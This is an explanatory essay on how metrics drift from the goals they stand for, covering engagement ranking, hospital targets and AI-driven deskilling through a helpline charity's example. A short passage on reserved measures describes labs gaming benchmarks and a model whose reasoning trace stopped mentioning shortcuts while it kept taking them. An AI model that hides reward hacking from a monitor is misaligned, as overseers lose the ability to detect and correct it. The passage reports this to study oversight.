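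Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad target sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the same case. The tool could identify the least biased of the three targets in the table from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data. It compares only the targets it is given, so someone still has to propose the better one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study which patient information a risk score should include. More information usually improves the prediction of cost, but this doesn't help if the extra detail reflects what makes people expensive to treat rather than what makes them ill.

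### Why managers stop seeing the gap

Accounting researchers use the word *surrogation* for managers' tendency to act as though the measure of a goal were the goal itself. It is close to Nguyen's value capture, but researchers have tested it in experiments. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers were less prone to surrogation when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic goal than when it depended on one.

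Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but surrogation also happens without it. *Surrogation*, a later experimental paper, found that the mere presence of a measure is enough, and supports the explanation that thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than thinking about the goal. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* is consistent with this. In brain regions that respond differently to concrete and abstract words, phrases naming a measure produced activity more like that for concrete words. Brain scans are limited evidence of how managers behave in a quarterly review, but together these findings make it unsafe to assume that managers without bonuses will remember what a number stands for.

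*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports another experiment, in which managers who had helped select the strategy showed less surrogation. This suggests that taking part in the original decision helps, so the charity should have its page written by people who helped decide what the helpline was for, along with some who have never used the dashboard. It could also ask each manager to describe a week in which average call length would improve while callers were worse off. A manager who can't think of one has probably stopped distinguishing the metric from the purpose.

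### Compare the metric with an independent measure

For this check, a measure is independent if its errors have different causes from the metric's. The count of chronic conditions came from medical records instead of bills, which was enough to expose a large gap. But it was not fully independent, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and lower bills. The true gap may have been wider than the count showed, which is one reason the blood tests were worth adding.

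A second set of comparisons comes from social media companies, whose software mostly ranks posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, replying or watching to the end. An obvious independent measure is to ask people whether they wanted to see the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

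Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Time spent therefore overstated how well the algorithm served users, and wrongly suggested that its political tweets were an improvement.

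What people say they want is also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the person's political opponents had dropped out. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. If a platform's purpose includes letting people hear from the other side, a user survey won't measure whether it does. The study re-ranked only about twenty tweets per person, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

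In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X users' values with those expressed in their feeds. They asked 715 Americans about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values in the participants' feeds, such as caring or tradition. Participants' own values matched those in posts from accounts they followed moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but their correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

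Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the result. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the weight given to replies. As with the hospital software, the average hides a difference between groups. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

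*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes several practical difficulties, including one that looks like extremal Goodhart. Facebook once asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, "good" answers were less common than average and "bad" answers more common. An organisation should therefore examine its highest-scoring results separately, since those are the ones it will reward and copy.

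The source of the sample also matters. If a feed selects posts for both engagement and quality, a poor post appears only if it is very engaging, and an unengaging post only if it is very good. Engagement and quality will then seem to conflict among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated across all posts. A charity risks a similar error if it rings back only the callers whose cases an adviser marked as closed, so it should choose at random from all callers.

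Survey questions need as much care as the metric. Workshop participants said that people nearly always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was unlikely to reveal errors in those measures.

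A survey may also find no change just because it is too small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experimenter needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and nearly 160,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01.

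The helpline cannot collect samples like these. If it rings back fifty callers a month and 70 per cent say their problem was solved, two such months can differ by as much as 18 percentage points through chance alone, so the charity would notice a collapse but not a slow decline. Comparing one full year with the next reduces the margin to about 5 points. In the meantime, the charity will probably learn more from listening to unhappy callers than from the percentage.

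### Run some tests for long enough

According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Many also keep a *holdback*, a group of users who go without new features for six to twelve months. The longer comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from the shorter one.

"Notifications: why less is more", a 2023 post by five of Facebook's analysts on the company blog *Analytics at Meta*, describes the best-known case of a result reversing over time. Facebook sent some users only the few notifications that a model expected them to rate 5 out of 5. Usage fell. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered, then rose above that of users who received the normal number of notifications.

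Cunningham and colleagues collect other cases in which the early and late results disagree:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Usage fell | Usage was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed several quality checks from its ranking for some users | Views of posts rose about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |

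The notifications trial should be read with caution because it is one company's account of its own product, and the analysts draw lessons about the direction of the effect, not its size. The team also extended the trial hoping for a particular result, and continuing an experiment until that result appears can mislead, although a gradual recovery over many months is less likely to be luck than one good week. More importantly, sending fewer notifications eventually raised usage, so Facebook never had to decide how much usage it would permanently give up to have more satisfied users. The trial is therefore better evidence for waiting to see long-term effects than for accepting a permanent loss of usage.

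Long tests also don't always uncover hidden harm. For nine years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the news feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much these users and users who saw advertisements valued Facebook. Several of the researchers worked at Meta. Their experiment gave participants a financial reason to say truthfully how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. Across 53,083 users, they found no significant difference between the two groups. Companies and journalists are also more likely to describe a test whose result reversed than one that confirmed the result of the first fortnight, so the table is weak evidence of how common reversals are.

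Changing what a system predicts can sometimes avoid a long wait for results. Instagram used to decide whether to send a daily digest of stories by predicting whether the user would click on it. Very active users often click, but they would have found the stories anyway. Engineers switched to estimating how much difference the notification would make, and they sent far fewer notifications with no drop in engagement (Meta, 2022). According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook's notification software also predicts how likely a user is to turn off push notifications. This gives the company an early sign of a harm that might otherwise take months to show up in usage.

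How long a test should run depends on how the harm would come about. Facebook users need time to change their habits. A tenant's case may take six months to reach a hearing, so a four-week trial of a new script cannot show whether the script prevents evictions. The blog post *You have another notification you didn't want or need* suggests that most companies lack the patience for a year-long trial. A holdback partly solves this, because the organisation can launch the change for nearly everyone and leave a small group on the old version for as long as it likes.

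Even a long randomised test misses harm that reaches both groups. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the platforms' experiments measured effects on viewers. If a ranking change encourages people to write angrier posts, users in the comparison group will see those posts too. Erosion can go undetected for the same reason. Suppose a charity's helpline randomly assigns callers to a new script or the old one, and the same advisers answer both sets of calls. If the new script erodes the advisers' skill, both groups get worse service and the comparison shows no difference. To detect this, the charity would have to randomise whole teams or test the advisers' skill directly.

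### Keep a measure in reserve

Someone will eventually propose making a good independent measure the target. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted survey answers to rank posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) described how the company had done so for Reels, its short videos. Each day, Meta asks a random selection of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's previous rules for guessing people's interests indicated a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 per cent, and Meta now uses the model's predictions to help choose which videos people see.

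In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Using what people say they like is an improvement on counting clicks. But the survey is now part of what Meta optimises, so higher survey ratings are weaker evidence than they used to be. If the model learned to favour videos that attract high ratings for some superficial reason, the ratings would still rise. Rule-breaking content also fell, by 0.34 per cent. That change is small but in one way more informative, because the new model's training target was people's interest in a video, not whether it broke the rules.

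Keeping some survey responses out of training would not fully restore the check. Meta could use those responses to test whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but not whether the question still reflects what people want, because they all answer that same question. To test that, Meta would need to ask a different question that no ranking model has learned to predict.

A survey can also lose its independence from the metric if the company picks the question that best predicts that metric. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses each from 18 countries. It favours asking people how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they just saw, because the answers best predict whether someone comes back the next day. In a 14-day test, using those answers in the ranking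 improved engagement, retention and content quality. The question is therefore useful for increasing return visits, but it is a poor way to find out whether those visits are good for people. "Was this video worth your time?", which predicted return visits less well, would be a better candidate for the reserve.

AI developers have long used *held-out benchmarks*, sets of test questions kept out of a model's training data, as reserved measures. If the questions leak into the training data, the model can score well by remembering answers. Even if the questions stay secret, a lab can still game the result by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models.

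On an ordinary benchmark, reporting only the best of many model versions inflates the score. Suppose a lab has 27 versions of a model, each of which would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and tests them on 500 secret questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average, so the lab can report more than 64 per cent without having improved the model or seen the questions. The benchmark's owner can limit this effect by limiting the number of attempts, publishing every score and writing new questions for the final test.

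A reserved measure can be a score, a person's opinion, or a record that people read for signs of trouble. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, for example, had doubts about the ChatGPT update of April 2025. An example of a record is the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer, which developers can check for evidence that a model is taking shortcuts instead of doing the task. This text is useful only as long as training gives the model no reason to make it look good, so some labs have a policy of not penalising what a model writes there.

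Google has such a policy, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an example of why. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts much less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer of them.

The same could happen at the helpline if a manager reprimanded advisers for admitting in their case notes that they had cut a call short. Yet a measure that never influences a decision is useless, and any influence creates some pressure to distort it. The charity can keep that pressure low by using its monthly call-backs only to detect problems. If the share of solved problems falls, a supervisor listens to recordings and looks for the cause, but the charity sets no targets or rankings based on the share. At some point a manager will propose using the call-back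 figure in staff appraisals because it is a much better measure than call length, which is true. The charity can agree once it has found another measure to keep free of targets, rankings and appraisals.

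## Measuring the loss of skills the purpose depends on

The charity's call-backs show whether tenants' problems get solved, but not whether the advisers could still solve them without the scripts, because advisers use the software on every call the charity samples. To measure the advisers' own ability, the charity has to observe some of them working without it.

AI companies have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these companies' usage records cover a great many people but show only what people get done, not what they learn. Experiments can show whether someone has learned to work without AI, but only for a few people at a time.

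Automated help can erode a skill in several ways. The simplest is lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, notes that doctors and trainees who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that made them good at it. People may also pay less attention when they expect a machine to catch what they miss, which can happen within days and may reverse as quickly. The slowest loss occurs when software takes over the simple cases that beginners learn on. The existing experts keep their skill, so the organisation notices the loss only once they leave.

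### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to find and remove *adenomas*, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates later develop fewer cancers. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, and it has raised detection in most randomised trials.

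Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had used AI software performed when it was off. Four Polish centres had installed the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those on AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after installation. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

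| Examinations | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 226 of 795 | 28.4 |
| After installation, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4 |
| After installation, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3 |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

A manager who looked only at the months after installation would have seen detection 2.9 points higher with the software than without it. But even with the software, detection was 3.1 points lower than before installation, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the trials' unassisted groups were already used to working with AI.

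The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when AI was marking growths. But their own study was observational, and other things changed at the four centres that winter. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Doctors may also have hurried because of the heavier workload, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

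The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The study covered one AI tool over six months. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, so any growths the doctors were missing were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

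### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

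| Endoscopists | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything from using it.

For the experienced group, this is fairly strong evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though the margin of error allows a fall of about five points. The evidence is much weaker for the inexperienced group, because three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

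The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the software, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may account for much of the Polish decline.

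*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others stayed about the same, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 in that study were experienced.

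A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to figures in the study's supplement. Doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more adenomas larger than 5 millimetres, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the centre did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. If the letter is right, the detection rate is itself diverging from its purpose, because a hospital could raise it by finding more tiny adenomas without preventing more cancers.

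*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Two later studies found no decline. Because the evidence is mixed, hospitals have good reason to measure unassisted detection, but not yet to assume that it is falling.

### How many cases it takes to notice

Measuring it is harder than it sounds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a clinic needs about this many unassisted examinations in each period:

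n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For the Polish figures, *p*₁ is 0.284 and *p*₂ is 0.224, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a fall half as large would need an *n* of about 3,400.

Each Polish centre did around 200 examinations in the three months before the software was installed. At that pace, one centre would need a year of data from before installation and another year's worth of unassisted examinations afterwards to reliably detect a six-point fall. If it compared one quarter with another, it would have a 28 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, so it would probably find nothing significant and conclude that its doctors' skills had not declined.

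The calculation also treats every examination as independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. Comparing the same doctors before and after removes their stable differences, but some doctors will change more than others, so some correlation can remain. With 42 examinations per doctor, as in Poland, even a remaining correlation of 0.02 raises n from 820 to about 1,500.

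Researchers can also underestimate the sample they need. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 examinations per phase in each experience group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. By the formula above, they needed about 1,370, and 688 gave them roughly an even chance. Their experienced group did over 1,000 per phase, which made them very likely to detect a fall as large as the Polish one unless the doctors' results were strongly clustered.

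Each doctor does too few examinations for individual tracking to be reliable. With about 40 examinations in each period, a doctor's rate could rise or fall by 20 percentage points through chance alone, so a clinic that reprimanded doctors whose rates had fallen would mostly be punishing them for chance variation.

A clinic that uses the software for every patient cannot do any of this, because it has no unassisted examinations to count. Researchers detected the Polish decline only because a trial happened to be switching the software off. To learn how a tool affects its staff, an organisation therefore has to record their performance before introducing the tool and keep some work unassisted afterwards.

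Several clinics can pool their results, or a clinic can test its doctors on recordings of patients known to have adenomas. Routine examinations are an inefficient test because many patients have nothing to find. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma. A detection rate of 28.4 per cent then means that doctors find one in 71 per cent of those patients, and a rate of 22.4 per cent means 56 per cent. Detecting a fall from 71 to 56 per cent takes about 160 recordings per period instead of 820 examinations. The clinic would have to mix in some normal recordings so that doctors didn't expect an adenoma every time, and watching a recording doesn't test how well a doctor handles the camera. People also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so a good score wouldn't prove that doctors are as attentive during routine examinations.

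### Experiments on persistence and learning

Outside medicine, researchers can randomly assign people to use AI and then remove it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised on problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, while the other practised without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem.

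| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group (%) | Solved, control (%) | Skipped, AI group (%) | Skipped, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before they saw the chatbot. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

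Participants would not have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI group had less practice, lost the chatbot without warning, and was paid the same whether or not its answers were right, so the result may reflect willingness to try more than ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they cannot tell how long the effect lasts. The result still matters for an organisation whose software sometimes fails, because the first hour without the software would be much like this experiment.

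In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the first test.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested work closer to a job. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, but everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into and fixed more errors during the tasks. Within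 the AI group, the seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny, but the pattern resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had handed in, compared with 4 per cent of the others. A teacher who marked only the code would have rated the AI group higher and missed the difference in recall.

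Other results are less worrying. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no significant effect of AI on how well people understood code, although the questions were easy enough that most people did well. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 programming students. Those who had learned with AI did much better, by 0.76 standard deviations, when they could use it in the final test, but when they could not, the difference was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, then, students who learned with AI were neither better nor worse at programming without it, which only the unassisted tests could show.

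### Whether anyone is still learning the job

All these studies concern people who already have a position in which they can learn. An organisation can also lose a skill by no longer recruiting beginners, and the loss takes so long to appear that no trial is likely to detect it.

Suppose the charity needs ten experts who can stop an eviction, and one of them leaves each year. Training takes three years and half of all recruits drop out, so the charity has to hire two a year. At the start of 2027 it buys software that handles the simple calls and stops hiring. Its wage bill falls at once. The last recruits, hired in 2026, qualify in 2029, so the number of experts stays at ten until then. In 2030 it drops to nine, and the managers start hiring again. The new recruits won't qualify until 2033, by which time the charity has seven experts, and hiring two a year will only keep it there.

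Some employers seem to be cutting back on beginners. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, reported a Stanford University estimate of a 13 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with other workers. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the economists' August 2026 update again found the strongest effects at entry level. The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026) describes a London advertising agency where one junior, using AI for research and first drafts, runs five client accounts that used to need a small team. The same article cites a survey of 1,500 British business leaders in which 51 per cent said that AI had affected their hiring.

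Yet most firms plan to keep hiring for entry-level jobs, according to a survey covered in Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026). Hiring plans are weaker evidence than payroll records, but both findings can be true if firms keep recruiting juniors in smaller numbers.

An organisation can find out whether its juniors are learning by counting how many people could do each critical task unaided today and estimating how many more will be able to in three years. Hiring figures and surveys don't measure this. The junior at the London agency, for example, may be getting five times the experience a junior used to get, or may be passing on drafts without ever having written one.

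### Keeping people in practice

Doctors most often propose scheduled unassisted work as a remedy. In a letter that responds to the Polish study and shares its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods without the AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

There is little evidence that regular unassisted work preserves skill, so it is easier to justify as a way to measure skill than to maintain it. At the Polish centres, the software was off in 47 per cent of examinations after installation, so if AI caused the decline, working unassisted nearly half the time did not prevent it. This may be because doctors who miss an adenoma usually never find out, so they practise without being corrected. A clinic could run the software in the background on AI-off days and show doctors afterwards what it had marked, though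 nobody seems to have tested this.

Aviation has dealt with the problem for much longer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study of pilots, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Airline pilots must also pass regular checks in a simulator, where an instructor can simulate an engine failure without endangering anybody. Aviation is therefore a good model for organising practice, but airlines have a regulator that requires it and simulators to do it in. For the charity, the nearest equivalent is a role-played call about an eviction hearing, with a lawyer from the law centre listening and commenting afterwards.

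Skill tests have better evidence behind them, at least for identifying who can work without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of an online programming site that doesn't prevent AI use. Two programmers on the site can produce the same work even if only one has learned from it. Yao linked these users to the entry lists of international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. The study is observational and elite contestants are unusual, but an employer who judges juniors by their AI-assisted work has the same difficulty telling who has learned from it.

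Supervising a skill test matters because people cheat even when they have little to gain. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, and the researchers ended up checking screen recordings. A skill test also works best as a reserved measure, because an adviser whose pay depends on the role-played call will practise role-played calls.

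Nobody has run a trial of protected training posts, meaning jobs that an organisation keeps for beginners even when software could do the work more cheaply. The case for them rests on the arithmetic of hiring and on the experiments showing that people learn less when a machine gives them the answers. Beginners in these posts can still use AI that guides them while they do the task themselves. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a robot while software showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They outperformed the control group and still did so in sessions without the guidance.

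The cost of asking for help may also affect how much skill people lose. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. An organisation could therefore have trainees write down their own answer before the software shows its suggestion. This is easy to try, and the organisation could check whether it works by testing trainees without the software.

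### Skills that can be let go

Measuring skills takes time, and much of that time would be wasted on skills that nobody needs any more. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish result may show "skill reallocation" instead of decline. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on bringing the whole bowel lining into view. In their view, the change does harm only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities they need when the software is absent, faulty or misleading.

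For many skills this is plainly right. The charity's advisers once knew the phone numbers of the local courts by heart, and no tenant is worse off because advisers now look them up. But the argument depends on the machine doing everything that people stop doing, and in Poland it may not have. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and detection with it on was lower than before it was installed, although the difference could have been due to chance. If doctors had moved their attention to something more valuable, other results might have improved, but the number of advanced adenomas they found stayed flat. Three months may have been too short for an improvement to appear.

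People still need a skill if they use it to notice a machine's mistakes, even when the machine is always available. The gap in Shen and Tamkin's error-finding questions is therefore more troubling than a gap in remembering commands would have been. People also need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which any calculator can do but which pupils have to understand before they can learn algebra.

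The charity can judge each skill by what would happen in a week without the software, who would notice if the software gave a wrong answer, and what beginners learn by doing the task themselves. Advisers don't need to remember court phone numbers, but some need to know how to stop an eviction, because a tenant with a hearing on Thursday can't wait for the software to be repaired, and only someone who knows the procedure would spot bad advice. If ten advisers are enough to cover the hearings and check the software's advice, the charity can concentrate the unassisted shifts and role-played calls on those ten and the recruits who will replace them.

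## Deciding whether restraint is worth its cost

Unassisted shifts, role-played calls and protected training posts cost money every year, and an organisation may never need the skills they preserve. The case for paying anyway has five premises:

1. The metric omits something the purpose needs.
2. Automated optimisation pushes down whatever the metric omits.
3. The damage shows late.
4. A lost capability takes a long time to rebuild.
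5. Holding back costs less than the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

If all five premises are true, the organisation should optimise less than it could. The premises apply to a particular metric in a particular setting, so the argument may hold for a helpline's conversations but not for its call routing. Each premise is also open to an objection that is correct in some cases.

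### Better metrics instead of less pressure

If a metric omits something important, the organisation could simply add it. *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, takes this view of software that assigns, monitors and evaluates people's work. It argues that the problem is the narrow goals employers set for the software, usually speed and cost, rather than optimisation itself. Employers could add workers' preferred tasks, hours and rest periods to those goals, and standard methods can balance several goals at once.

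For things people can name and count, such as rest periods, this is better than restraint, because the employer keeps most of the efficiency and the workers get the rest periods. Other omissions are harder to fix. CEPS accepts that administrative data don't show what workers prefer or whether they find a system fair, so employers would have to keep asking them.

Adding measures can also go wrong. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, compared how England and Wales managed their hospitals in the early 2000s. The government rated English hospitals mainly on nine targets, six of them about waiting times, but about forty other measures also counted, and inspectors visited. Besley and colleagues think these checks discouraged hospitals from neglecting the rest of their work. But Welsh hospitals had 104 targets in 2003–04, and auditors found confusion about which ones mattered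 most.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's model as showing that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent significant distortion. The tenants' charity could and should start counting repeat calls now. But it has no good monthly figure for whether enough of its advisers could stop an eviction, because so few callers have a hearing in any month.

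### Hospital targets that served patients

Optimising a metric that has gaps does not necessarily make them worse. The best-studied example comes from English hospitals, where in 2000 patients could wait up to 18 months for non-emergency treatment after a specialist had decided they needed it. The government cut the maximum wait in stages to 6 months by the end of 2005. It also published a rating of zero to three stars for every hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals). Six of the 12 trusts with no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". Scotland and Wales, which had recently taken charge of their own health services, did not copy it.

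In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues measured how much English results changed between 1997–99 and 2000–04 and subtracted the change in Scotland. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
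| Wait at the 10th and 25th percentiles | About 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
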